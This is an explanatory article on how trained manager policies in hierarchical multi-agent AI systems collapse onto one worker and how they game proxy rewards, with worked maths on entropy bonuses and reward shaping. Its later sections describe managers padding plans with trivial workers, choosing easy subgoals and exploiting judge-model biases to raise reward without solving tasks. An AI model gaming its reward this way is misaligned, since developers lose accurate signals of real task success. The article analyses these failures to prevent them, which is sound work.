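# Failure modes of manager-worker policies in hierarchical multi-agent AI systems

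## What managers and workers are, and how collapse is measured

A hierarchical multi-agent AI system splits work between two levels. A high-level policy, the manager, decides which worker acts next and what material it receives. Workers can be language models, software tools, smaller learned policies, or verifiers that check an answer. Developers build systems this way because a team of specialised workers can solve tasks that no single worker can, and because workers that cost less to run can take the easy tasks. Training can fail by producing a manager that sends nearly all work to one worker when the tasks need several, which is known as collapse. It can also produce a manager whose plans raise the measured reward without serving the goal that the reward is meant to represent.

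A research assistant might have a manager and three workers: a searcher that finds documents, a coder that writes and runs programs, and a checker that compares a draft answer with its sources. If a user asks whether rents in Lisbon have risen faster than wages since 2015, a good manager calls the searcher to find the rent and wage data, the coder to compute their growth rates, and the checker to compare the result with the documents, and then stops. A question about the date of a treaty needs only the searcher.

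Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, give this process a formal shape. At each step the manager either stops or picks a pair: a worker, and a subset of the earlier outputs for that worker to read. Every call has a cost, and when the manager stops, a task reward R between 0 and 1 scores the outcome. Training looks for the manager with the highest average value of

R − λ × (total cost of the calls),

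where λ sets how heavily cost weighs against quality. The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of worker, since a checker that receives the draft without the documents has nothing to check it against.

### Three forms of manager

The oldest form, a policy over options, comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) traces the formalism to 1999 work by Sutton and colleagues. An option has three parts: a rule for where it may start, a low-level policy that picks actions while it runs, and a function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The manager selects an option, and in the simplest arrangement that option keeps control until it stops. The searcher is an option if it starts when a fact is missing, chooses its own queries and clicks, and stops when it has found the document. Some methods,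 such as option-critic, learn the options together with the policy that selects them.

A router makes one choice per query. Routers were developed because large language models are expensive to run. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) describes the idea as a lightweight model sending easy queries to inexpensive models and hard ones to stronger models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) cites FrugalGPT and RouteLLM among the early examples. FrugalGPT learns cascades across several models, and RouteLLM uses preference data to learn when a query needs the stronger of two models.

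An orchestrator directs a whole run, as the manager of the research assistant does. Earlier systems were hand-built teams of language models with fixed roles and fixed lines of communication. Later systems searched automatically for better team structures but, as Liu and Xiong note, largely settled the structure before the run began. Recent systems train a central orchestrator to decide at every step based on what the workers have returned, and some can also create workers during the run. A survey by Zhang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, treats Kimi K2.5 as the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator, which in this system can create up to 100 sub-agents.

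Many managers have had no such training. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) starts with a planning system in which a general language model reads the state of the task in its prompt and names the next agent. The paper replaces that model with a policy that chooses among 21 agents and learns from runs that ended in a valid plan. A manager that is only prompted can also overuse a worker, but remedies that change a manager's training signal do not apply to it.

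### How a manager learns

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trying actions and scoring the results with a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A manager's actions are mostly calls to workers. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in small steps toward higher expected reward. In practice, actions that led to better results than expected become more probable, and the others become less probable.

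Judging whether an attempt went better than expected requires an estimate of the expected reward. A second network can predict it. Group-relative training instead runs the system on the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group's average reward. Suppose the research assistant tries the Lisbon question four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Three attempts succeed, and one, which skipped the coder, fails. The average is 0.75, so each success scores +0.25 and the failure scores −0.75. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards.) If all four attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and the manager learns nothing from the question. In the simplest version, all the decisions in an attempt share its score, so a pointless call in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

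Developers also have to decide which parts of the system learn. Zhang distinguishes three regimes.

When the workers are frozen, training changes only the manager's parameters. Zhang calls this regime the cheapest and the most common in practice. However, it can't fix a worker's weaknesses. If the coder is bad at statistics, the manager can only learn to work around that.

In joint training, the manager and workers learn together from the team's result. The workers can now improve, but the manager has to choose among them while their abilities are changing, partly because of its own choices. Zhang reports that naive joint training with group-relative scores is unstable, and that normalising the scores separately for each agent helps.

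The remaining regime gives each level its own training signal. The manager might learn from the final answer while the searcher learns from whether it found the right document. Hierarchical reinforcement learning has long worked this way. Klissarov and colleagues define an option reward, which is internal to the option and distinct from the environment's reward, and the low-level policy typically learns to maximise it. The two levels can also share a model, as in one system that Zhang describes, where a single language model acts as both planner and worker and receives a different score for each role. Separate signals require more engineering and add a reward that developers can get wrong.

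### Collapse and justified concentration

Collapse means that a manager relies on one worker more than the tasks justify. A manager that always calls the coder is correct if the coder handles every question at least as well as the searcher and the checker, and costs no more to run.

Shihab and colleagues give the exact condition under which a router that aims only at accuracy should always choose the same worker. Each worker has some probability of success given everything the router can observe before it chooses, such as the text of the query. Always choosing the worker with the best overall record is optimal if and only if no observation that actually occurs gives another worker a higher probability. That worker need not be the best on every task. Others may solve many questions that it fails, but the router cannot take advantage of this if nothing in the query reveals which questions those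 are. An orchestrator also reads intermediate results, so concentrating on one worker could be justified in a router but unjustified in an orchestrator with the same workers.

Cost can also justify concentration. *LLMRank* (2025) reports the choices of an oracle router, a reference standard that uses every worker's actual result on each task to pick the cheapest of the best performers. On the Abstract2Title benchmark, the oracle sent 99.61% of the prompts to one small model, Mistral-7B, which was cheap and accurate enough. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, no model received more than 28.67%. A router that sends 99% of its queries to Mistral-7B is therefore doing well on Abstract2Title but has collapsed on GSM8K.

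Orchestrators that can spawn parallel workers can undergo serial collapse, a variant in which the manager never spawns workers and does all the work as a single agent. An obvious countermeasure is to reward parallel work, but the number of workers running is a proxy reward, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. A manager can raise it by spawning workers with nothing useful to do, a failure called spurious parallelism. Zhang notes that the designers of Kimi K2.5 included a term against each problem in its reward. The research assistant could fail in the same way if its developers rewarded the number of claims that the checker approves. The manager might then send the checker many trivially true statements. All three workers would look busy, so statistics about which workers get called, which can help detect collapse, would not reveal the problem. Detecting an exploited proxy requires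 judging the results separately.

### Four measures of collapse

The simplest measure of collapse is the largest p(w), where p(w) is the fraction of all calls that go to worker w. Lai and colleagues use a version of it, the call rate of the strongest model. For several routers on RouterBench, this rate approaches 100% under generous budgets, while the oracle's stays below 20%. The largest share is easy to interpret but doesn't show whether any workers are idle. If the research assistant splits its calls equally between the searcher and the coder and never calls the checker, the largest share is only 50%. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) uses a score that detects this case, 1 − N × (smallest p(w)), where N is the number of workers. The score reaches its maximum of 1 if any worker is never called. The paper applies it where there are as many equally common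 kinds of task as workers, so an idle worker is always a bad sign, but in other settings an idle worker may simply not be needed.

The entropy of overall use takes all the shares into account:

H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w).

The entropy of the workers' shares is zero when one worker receives everything and highest, at log₂ n for n workers, when all receive the same amount. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 1.30 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three workers. *Modular Networks* (2018) computes this entropy over a batch of inputs and treats a low value as the mark of collapse. It also computes the average uncertainty of the choice for each single input, which is a different entropy and should be low. The two are easy to confuse. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) tracks the entropy of an orchestrator's choice from moment to moment in a run. That measure is near zero both for a manager that confidently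 picks the right specialist and for one that confidently picks the same worker every time.

Mutual information brings in the tasks. With p(t) for the fraction of calls that concern tasks of kind t, and p(t,w) for the fraction that concern kind t and go to worker w, it is

I(T;W) = Σ p(t,w) log₂ [ p(t,w) / (p(t) p(w)) ].

The mutual information between task type and worker measures how much knowing the kind of task reduces uncertainty about which worker the manager will choose. It equals the entropy of overall worker use minus the average entropy within each kind of task. Biologists measure division of labour in much the same way. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasp colonies, uses related indices to describe how far the task predicts the individual that does it, and how far the individual predicts the task.

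The gap to an oracle router is the oracle's success rate minus the manager's. It needs to be reported with a second gap, between the oracle and the best single worker, which Shihab and colleagues show equals the probability that this worker fails while at least one other succeeds. The second gap is the most that choosing among the workers could add to the best single worker's success rate, and a manager that always calls that worker gains none of it.

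An example shows how the measures differ. Half of the tasks are search questions and half are programming problems. There are two workers, a searcher and a coder, and each solves every task of its own kind and none of the other. The specialised manager sends each task to the right worker, the random one picks either worker with equal probability, the collapsed one always picks the coder, and the reversed one sends every task to the wrong worker.

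| Manager | Share of most-used worker | Entropy of overall use | Mutual information | Gap to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 points |
| Random | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50 points |
| Collapsed | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50 points |
| Reversed | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100 points |

With the specialised manager, only two combinations of task and worker occur. Each occurs half of the time and contributes 0.5 × log₂ (0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 bits. With the random manager, each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time, so every logarithm is log₂ (0.25 / 0.25) = 0.

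The entropy of overall use is the same for the specialised and the random manager, so it cannot distinguish specialisation from random choice. Mittal and colleagues similarly note that, on their own scores, uniformly random use shows little collapse but poor specialisation. A training method that raises usage entropy may therefore only have made the manager's choices noisier.

Mutual information distinguishes those two managers, but the reversed manager gets the maximum score. This hardly matters when the workers also learn, because they can adapt to whatever assignment the manager settles on. When the workers are frozen, the reversed assignment ruins performance, and only the gap to the oracle reveals the problem. The gap also distinguishes collapse from justified concentration. If the coder could solve every task of both kinds, the collapsed manager would still have zero entropy and zero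 mutual information, but its gap would fall from 50 points to zero.

The gap is not a sufficient measure by itself. The oracle selects a worker after every answer has been scored, whereas a router has to choose beforehand. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) gives this as a likely reason why the many routers it tested stay far below the oracle. Chance also inflates the gap. If two identical workers each answer correctly half of the time, independently of one another, the oracle has a 75% success rate and the gap is 25 points. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) examined five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their training seed. In one comparison the estimated gap was 0.113, and their test for sampling noise reproduced 0.096 of it. In a control with real and predictable specialisation, a router recovered about half of the gap.

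Mutual information has a similar weakness in small samples. If an evaluation contains one search question and one programming problem, a manager that chooses between two workers at random will send the two tasks to different workers half the time, and then score the maximum of 1 bit. The score also depends on how the evaluator categorises tasks. A manager that sends statistics and web programming to different workers shows no specialisation if the evaluator labels both "coding".

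## Theory of why a learning manager settles on one worker

The simplest setting in which a manager can collapse onto one worker has one kind of task and two workers, A and B. A earns an average reward of rA and B earns an average of rB. The manager calls one worker at a time and sees only that worker's reward. Theorists call this a bandit problem, and most of the exact results about collapse come from it.

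### The update for two workers

The manager stores one number for each worker, θA and θB, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p = exp(θA) / (exp(θA) + exp(θB)).

Here p is the probability of calling A. The difference z = θA − θB is the log-odds of A, because p/(1−p) = exp(z). The expected reward is p·rA + (1−p)·rB. Raising θA raises p at the rate p(1−p), and raising θB lowers p at the same rate, so the gradient of the expected reward is p(1−p)(rA − rB) for θA and the negative of that for θB. With a learning rate (step size) of η, one average update changes the log-odds by

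change in z = 2η × p(1−p) × (rA − rB).

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the matching rule for any number of workers. Each worker's number changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average.

With two workers, the average update always favours the better one, but it becomes small when the manager sends nearly all its calls to one worker. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so for the same difference in reward, the average update is about 25 times smaller when the manager sends 99% of its calls to A than when it splits them evenly. Suppose B is better by 0.2 and η is 0.1. Adding up the average updates gives the time the manager needs to return to an even split.

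| A's share at the start | Updates to reach an even split |
|---|---|
| 60% | 41 |
| 90% | 332 |
| 99% | about 2,700 |
| 99.9% | about 25,300 |

For a manager that has already committed to A, the wait grows roughly in proportion to the odds in A's favour.

Group-relative training has the same weakness. If the manager tries each task eight times and B's share is 1%, the chance that a group contains no attempt with B is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. A router learns nothing about its choice of worker from such a group, because all eight attempts use A and their relative scores add up to zero. A group would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of including B at least once.

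### Missing comparisons and shared rewards

If the manager never calls worker B, its records are the same whether B would succeed on 20% of the tasks or on 90%. More training on the same kind of data does not help, because the data do not include the results of delegations the manager did not make. The same problem applies to the decision to create a worker. Zhang treats the non-identifiability of an orchestrator's spawn decisions as one of two observations that organise the field.

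The other is credit diffusion, which arises when every decision in a run receives the same team reward. If calling the checker raises the research assistant's success rate from 70% to 75%, the shared reward favours the checker over many runs, but the outcome of any single run depends mostly on the searcher and the coder. To detect the five-point difference at twice its standard error, developers would need about 640 runs with the checker and 640 without. If the manager already calls the checker 99% of the time, they would need about 34,000 runs in total, because so few runs leave the checker out.

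A direct solution is to repeat a run with one delegation changed and compare the results, which requires extra runs. Few training methods do anything like this. Of the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026, only one, C3, explicitly estimates the counterfactual effect of individual messages, and none trains the decision to stop.

### Convergence results

When the workers are fixed, theory gives some reason to expect a learning manager to settle on the best one. Mei and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients always converges to the best action. They showed that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and that the method cannot converge faster than this. The constant in the rate depends on the lowest probability that the best action has during training. From a uniform start with K actions, that probability never falls below 1/K. A manager built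 on a pretrained language model may start with strong preferences, in which case the 1/K bound does not apply.

An example in the same paper shows how much the starting probabilities matter. Three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. When the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs more than 7,000. In the second case the average reward is about 0.15, so both good actions are far better than average, but the second-best action is five times as likely to be chosen as the best. The number that sets its probability therefore grows more than four times as fast. By the time the worst action has become unlikely, the policy mostly chooses the second-best action, and it shifts to the best one slowly because their rewards differ by only 0.1.

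Workers that are worse than a mediocre favourite can pull the average down, which makes the favourite look better than average and increases its share further. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Their method weights each term of the gradient so that rare, below-average actions contribute almost nothing. With this weighting, the example above takes far fewer updates. Their bound on the escape time still contains the factor 1/ε, where ε is the combined share of all workers other than the favourite. With only two workers, the limiting form of their method escapes from near certainty no faster than ordinary policy gradient, because there is no third worker whose influence it could remove.

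These results assume exact gradients, but real managers estimate the gradient from the calls they make. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled version also converges to the best action with probability 1, at any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have exactly the same average reward. The softmax factor that slows escape also slows commitment to a single action, so the method always keeps sampling at least two actions. Natural and normalised policy gradient are more aggressive and are faster when gradients are exact, but with sampled gradients they have some probability of choosing the same inferior action forever. The sampled softmax method is still sensitive to a bad start, as *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) notes.

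Convergence in the limit is a poor guide to a training run of fixed length. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time approximation with two nearly equal good actions and many bad ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, on the order of the square of the gap between the two good actions (0.0025 for a gap of 0.05), training "picks a winner" between them at random while it eliminates the bad ones. The total loss then grows linearly with the number of rounds throughout the period the theorem covers. A manager with two strong coders and many weak workers would be in a similar position.

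*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) has since given a more favourable result for the same continuous model. It proves convergence at any constant learning rate, and a total loss that grows only logarithmically with time if the learning rate is below a threshold proportional to the gap divided by the number of actions. This is consistent with Lattimore's result because the bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions. For ten actions whose gaps to the best range from 0.01 to 1, this constant exceeds 10¹⁶. The logarithmic guarantee is therefore informative for a few workers of clearly different quality, but it barely limits the possible loss for a large pool with close competitors.

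Orchestrators make many decisions in a run, which can make learning much slower. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs multi-step problems in which the number of updates grows at least exponentially with the effective length of the task, even with exact gradients and a benign start. Those problems are worst cases, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. A manager is also usually a neural network, so an update for one kind of task changes its choices on others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result for arbitrary learning rates to linear models, but only if the features that describe the actions meet certain conditions. Mei and Osband give an exact counterexample in which their own method gets stuck at an inferior policy because different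 situations share parameters. In their tests on images of handwritten digits, however, a network with shared parameters recovered from bad starts faster with their method than with ordinary policy gradient.

Low-level policies can commit too early in the same way, which Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, call policy necrosis.

### Workers that improve with use

All of these theorems assume that the workers stay the same. In joint training, a worker that receives more calls also gets more practice. A manager that prefers A therefore makes A better, which gives it a stronger reason to prefer A.

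Suppose A starts with a success rate of 0.6 and can reach at most 0.7, while B starts at 0.4 and can reach 0.9. Each call to a worker closes 1% of the gap between its current success rate and its maximum. If the manager called them equally often, both would reach 0.65 after 69 calls each, and B would be better from then on.

A learning manager does not wait for this. The outcome depends on whether it commits faster than B improves. The following figures come from tracking the average update, with one update per task and an even split at the start:

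- With a learning rate of 0.1, A's share peaks at about 69%. B draws level after about 220 tasks, and the manager then moves towards B.
- With a learning rate of 0.5, A's share passes 99% after about 640 tasks. By then B has had only 32 calls and has a success rate of 0.54. B now needs roughly 180,000 tasks to draw level, because its share keeps shrinking while it is behind.

In any training run of ordinary length, the second team stays at 0.7 when it could have reached 0.9. The manager's ranking of the workers is correct, since A has been better than B the whole time, and an evaluation after 640 tasks would confirm this. The gap to an oracle router does not reveal the loss either, because the oracle also chooses among the workers in their current state. To find the problem, developers would have to train B on its own for a while and measure its performance.

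The loop can also start by chance between two identical workers. If one happens to succeed a few more times early on, the manager may call it more often, and the extra practice then makes it better.

Freezing the workers removes the loop. In the example, A would stay at 0.6 and B at 0.4, and sending everything to A would be correct. A manager with frozen workers can still settle on the wrong one because of a bad start, an unlucky sample, or slow learning once it almost always picks the same worker. That error is easier to find because the workers' success rates do not change. Developers can run both workers on the same tasks at any time and compare the results with the manager's choices. When the workers are still learning, the same test measures only what they can do now.

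### Why the task reward does not call for several workers

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, training on reward alone gives a manager no reason to prefer several workers, or options, because the maximum reward is the same with many options, one or none. Klissarov and colleagues point out that primitive actions, the basic moves available in the environment, are always enough to represent an optimal policy. Whatever an option achieves over ten steps, a policy without options can achieve by choosing the same ten actions one at a time. A single option that contains the whole optimal policy would also earn the same reward.

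A fixed set of options can even lower the maximum achievable reward. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Options can still help by making exploration more efficient, making it easier to trace a result to the decision that caused it, and carrying skills over to new tasks. These benefits appear during learning or on later tasks, and the reward on the current task reflects them only indirectly.

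The argument applies only partly to language-model teams. If a manager can search, program and check its own work as well as its workers can, it can earn the full reward alone, and serial collapse does not reduce accuracy. If the coder has tools or abilities that the manager lacks, the task reward favours calling the coder, because the manager cannot reproduce its work step by step. Limits on time and on how much text a model can read at once can also make delegation worthwhile.

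When several workers are equally accurate, cost decides. Once the objective includes costs, weighted by λ as before, the two-worker update for workers with equal success rates becomes

change in z = 2η × p(1−p) × λ × (cost of B − cost of A).

The manager therefore shifts towards the lower-cost worker, and this concentration is justified. When the success rates differ, calling the higher-cost worker is worthwhile only if its success rate exceeds the other's by more than λ times the difference in cost. In joint training, this rule can exclude a higher-cost worker that would have met the threshold after more training.

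If the costs are equal too, the average update is zero and only sampling noise moves the log-odds. The log-odds then follow a random walk, and because the steps are smallest when the manager is nearly certain, it spends most of its time strongly favoring one worker or the other. This does no harm if the workers are frozen, since they are interchangeable. But a manager's strong preference is not by itself evidence that training favored one worker because the workers differ.

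### The optimum under an entropy bonus

The most common countermeasure is an entropy bonus. It adds τ times the entropy of the manager's choice to the reward, where the temperature τ sets the strength of the bonus. Using natural logarithms, the objective for two workers is

p·rA + (1−p)·rB − τ [p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)].

Shifting a small amount of probability from B to A changes this at the rate (rA − rB) − τ ln(p/(1−p)). At the optimum the rate is zero, so p/(1−p) = exp((rA − rB)/τ). The same reasoning for any number of workers gives

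p(w) proportional to exp(r(w)/τ).

With a reward gap of 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so B still gets 11.9% of the calls. If A really is better by 0.2, those calls lower the manager's average reward by about 0.024.

The bonus also changes the training update, which now contains (rA − rB) − τz in place of rA − rB. At p = 0.99 the log-odds z are 4.6, so with τ = 0.1 the bonus pushes towards B as strongly as a reward advantage of 0.46 would, which outweighs a true advantage of 0.2 for A. Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients the error relative to the new optimum shrinks exponentially, compared with a rate of 1/t without the bonus. However, the update still contains the factor p(1−p), so a manager that starts very close to certainty still moves slowly at first.

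In the practice example, the bonus would prevent the bad outcome. With τ = 0.1 and the faster learning rate, B's share on the average path never falls below 11.9%. B needs at most 92 calls to overtake A, even if A has already reached its ceiling, so it catches up within 800 tasks instead of about 180,000. Once B has reached 0.9, A still gets 11.9% of the calls, so the manager loses the 0.024 for as long as the bonus stays on.

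This protection depends on the size of the reward gap. At the same temperature, the weaker worker gets 0.7% of the calls with a gap of 0.5, and fewer than one in 20,000 with a gap of 1. A worker that starts out very weak may therefore get almost no practice. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten, so a temperature that works in one system may do nothing in another.

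The bonus also does not direct calls to where they would be most informative. Mei and colleagues note that the exploration it encourages does not depend on uncertainty about the rewards. If two workers have the same average reward so far, they get the same share of calls, even if one average is based on 10,000 calls and the other on five. The bonus also gives calls to workers that have already proved useless. And because it rewards uncertainty in each choice, it discourages specialisation.

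The formula above applies only if developers compute the entropy over the manager's choice of worker. If they compute it over the words that a language-model manager writes, the manager can earn the bonus by varying its phrasing while always calling the same worker.

Developers can avoid the permanent loss of reward by removing the bonus later. Mei and colleagues analyse a two-stage schedule that trains with the bonus until the best action is also the most probable one, then continues with ordinary policy gradient. Their bound on the length of the first stage grows with exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1, so a weaker bonus may have to run much longer. They also tried lowering τ gradually but could prove only partial results. Both analyses assume fixed rewards. If the workers are still improving, switching the bonus off too early allows the practice loop to start again.

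## Theory of how a manager's plans exploit a proxy reward

Some manager failures arise because the reward measures something other than what the developers want, though a manager can collapse onto one worker even when the reward measures exactly that. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high proxy reward but does poorly at the goal that reward is meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

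A hierarchy adds two ways for a policy to exploit a proxy reward. Developers often reward the manager for properties of its plan, such as the number of workers it spawns, the subtasks they finish, the messages they exchange, the cost of the run, or the score a judge model gives the plan. A plan can do well on these measures but achieve little. The manager also sets the subgoals that determine the workers' rewards, so every worker can meet its subgoal while the task as a whole fails.

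The Lisbon question shows how the second error can happen. The manager asks the searcher for a table of rents and a table of wages, asks the coder for the growth rate of each, and asks the checker to confirm that every number in the draft appears in the documents. The searcher returns rents for Lisbon but wages for the whole of Portugal. The coder's arithmetic is right, and the checker approves the draft. Every worker has met its subgoal, but the answer compares Lisbon's rents with Portugal's wages instead of Lisbon's.

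### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) introduced the division of rewards between levels. Each manager sets a task for the level below, which sets smaller tasks for the next level, until the lowest level acts in the world. Under a rule called reward hiding, a worker is rewarded if and only if it completes its assigned task, regardless of whether its actions achieve what the manager wanted. Under a second rule, information hiding, the worker is not told the manager's own task.

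Reward hiding lets workers become competent before the system first reaches its overall goal. Dayan and Hinton tested this on a maze of 32 × 32 squares, divided into quarters at each level. The feudal system learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first, then became much faster, and the same pattern appeared after they moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either method, so they advised caution about the comparison.

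The workers' subgoals in this design are proxies, but the top manager's reward still depends on reaching the real goal. A manager that sets useless subgoals therefore gets less reward and learns to set better ones. Dayan and Hinton also let a manager learn from an outcome only if the levels below had done what it ordered. Otherwise it could learn that "go north" was a good order when the worker had gone south.

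Some errors remained after training. At one square beside the barrier, the system still tended to go north, although south was better, because of how the designers had divided the maze. Information hiding can make such errors harder to correct. Dayan and Hinton note that a worker that knew the higher-level task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. A searcher that knows only its subgoal cannot tell that national wages are the wrong data.

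The maze program could also check exactly whether the agent had moved to the region the manager named, but many language-model systems have no such test for subtasks like "summarise the relevant evidence". If developers then reward the manager for finished subtasks as well as for task success, they weaken the correction that the task reward provides. The manager gains by setting easy subgoals and the workers gain by meeting them, so both rewards can rise while task success stays the same or falls.

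### A bonus for finished workers

Suppose developers want to prevent serial collapse, so they set the manager's reward to

task success + λ × (number of finished workers).

Here λ is the bonus for each worker that finishes, not the weight on cost as in earlier formulas. An honest plan uses three workers and succeeds 80% of the time, while a padded plan gives 20 workers trivial jobs and succeeds 60% of the time.

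| Plan | Task success | Finished workers | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Reward at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 3 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Padded | 60% | 20 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

Padding earns the manager a higher reward when 0.6 + 20λ is greater than 0.8 + 3λ, or when λ exceeds 0.2/17 (about 0.012). The threshold depends on how many workers the manager can spawn. With 100 trivial workers and the same 60% success rate, it falls to 0.2/97 (about 0.002), so a bonus that was safe in a small system can fail after developers raise the limit on workers.

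The threshold exists only because padding lowers the success rate in this example. If the manager instead kept its three useful workers and added 17 trivial ones that did not lower the success rate, padding would increase its reward at any positive λ. A penalty of more than λ per worker would remove that incentive, but it would also exceed the bonus for each useful worker, so the bonus would no longer encourage the manager to spawn them.

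Developers could give the bonus only when the task succeeds. The honest plan's expected reward is then 0.8 × (1 + 3λ) and the padded plan's is 0.6 × (1 + 20λ), which raises the threshold for λ to about 0.021. This helps, but a manager can still increase its reward by adding harmless workers to an honest plan.

Group-relative training can make even a tiny bonus harmful. Suppose the manager tries a task twice, once with each plan, and the training method divides the rewards by their spread. The attempt with the higher reward then always scores +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. If the outcomes are independent, both attempts succeed or both fail 56% of the time, and in those cases the bonus alone puts the padded plan ahead. The padded plan also wins in the 12% of cases where only it succeeds, so it wins at least 68% of the comparisons at any positive λ. Larger groups usually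 contain both successes and failures, which weakens the effect. The effect returns on tasks that the system always solves or always fails, because only the bonus then distinguishes the attempts.

Rewarding the completion rate, the fraction of spawned workers that finish, removes the direct reward for spawning more workers but favours subtasks that are easy to finish. Suppose a plan has three useful subtasks that finish 90%, 90% and 60% of the time, for an average rate of 80%. If the manager replaces the hardest one, comparing conflicting sources, with a spelling check that always finishes, the rate rises to about 93%. With a weight of 0.5 on the completion rate, this change increases the total reward as long as it lowers task success by less than 6.7 percentage points. The manager can also keep all three subtasks and add 17 workers with trivial subtasks that always finish, which raises the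 rate to 97%. A completion term, such as the one in Kimi K2.5's reward, therefore discourages spawning workers that never finish, but not spawning workers with nothing useful to do.

A judge model could score whether each subtask was worth doing, but the manager would then have an incentive to exploit the judge's errors, such as a bias toward whichever answer comes first. Zhang argues more broadly that if a reward combines the task outcome with a judge model's rating and scores for intermediate steps and tool use, only the outcome is tied to ground truth, and each other term gives the policy something else to exploit. Zhang suggests this may explain why methods with many reward terms tend to report smaller gains, but treats it as a hypothesis because the published results are not comparable.

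### Added rewards that leave the best plan unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards developers can add without changing the best policy. The method, called potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

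where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Adding F leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the potential. Ng and colleagues also showed that the form is necessary, apart from harmless rescaling of the whole reward: any other addition may make an inferior policy optimal unless developers know more about the task.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). Over a run from state s₀ to state s_N, the added rewards are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. All the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

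total added reward = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every plan starts in the same state, so Φ(s₀) cannot favour one over another, but the final state depends on the plan, so its potential can. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) shows that the guarantee can therefore fail when runs end in different states, and that setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops restores it. In his example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the worse ending receives 1,000 and the better one 110.

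A bonus for finished workers has this flaw because it is never subtracted at the end. Suppose the potential Φ is λ times the number of workers that have finished so far. Each completion then adds λ, just as the bonus does. But potential-based shaping requires Φ to return to zero at the end, so the final step subtracts 20λ from the padded plan's reward and 3λ from the honest plan's. The rewards then differ only in task success, which is 0.6 for the padded plan and 0.8 for the honest one. Without that subtraction, the number of workers still affects the total.

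Potential-based shaping, the harmless version of the bonus, does nothing for a manager trained only on the total reward of each attempt, because the bonus cancels before the manager learns from it. It can help methods that learn from rewards at each step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proved that, for several such methods, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different value estimates. The manager would start by assuming that states with more finished workers are better, then correct that assumption from experience. An estimate of the chance of completing the task would be a more useful potential, since it would rise when the searcher finds the right table but not when a worker with a trivial task finishes.

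In joint training, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Grześ reports earlier proofs that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria, even when each agent has its own potential, and notes that a nonzero potential at the end of a run can create a new one. Shaping may still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. It also cannot correct flaws in the reward it is added to. If "task success" is a judge's score, the best policy under that score stays the best, even if it exploits the judge.

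### Fading the bonus to zero

Developers can also reduce λ to zero during training, as described in the Kimi K2.5 report. The bonus encourages the manager to try parallel work early on, but by the end the reward depends only on task success. In the padding example, the honest plan earns a higher average reward once λ falls below 0.012.

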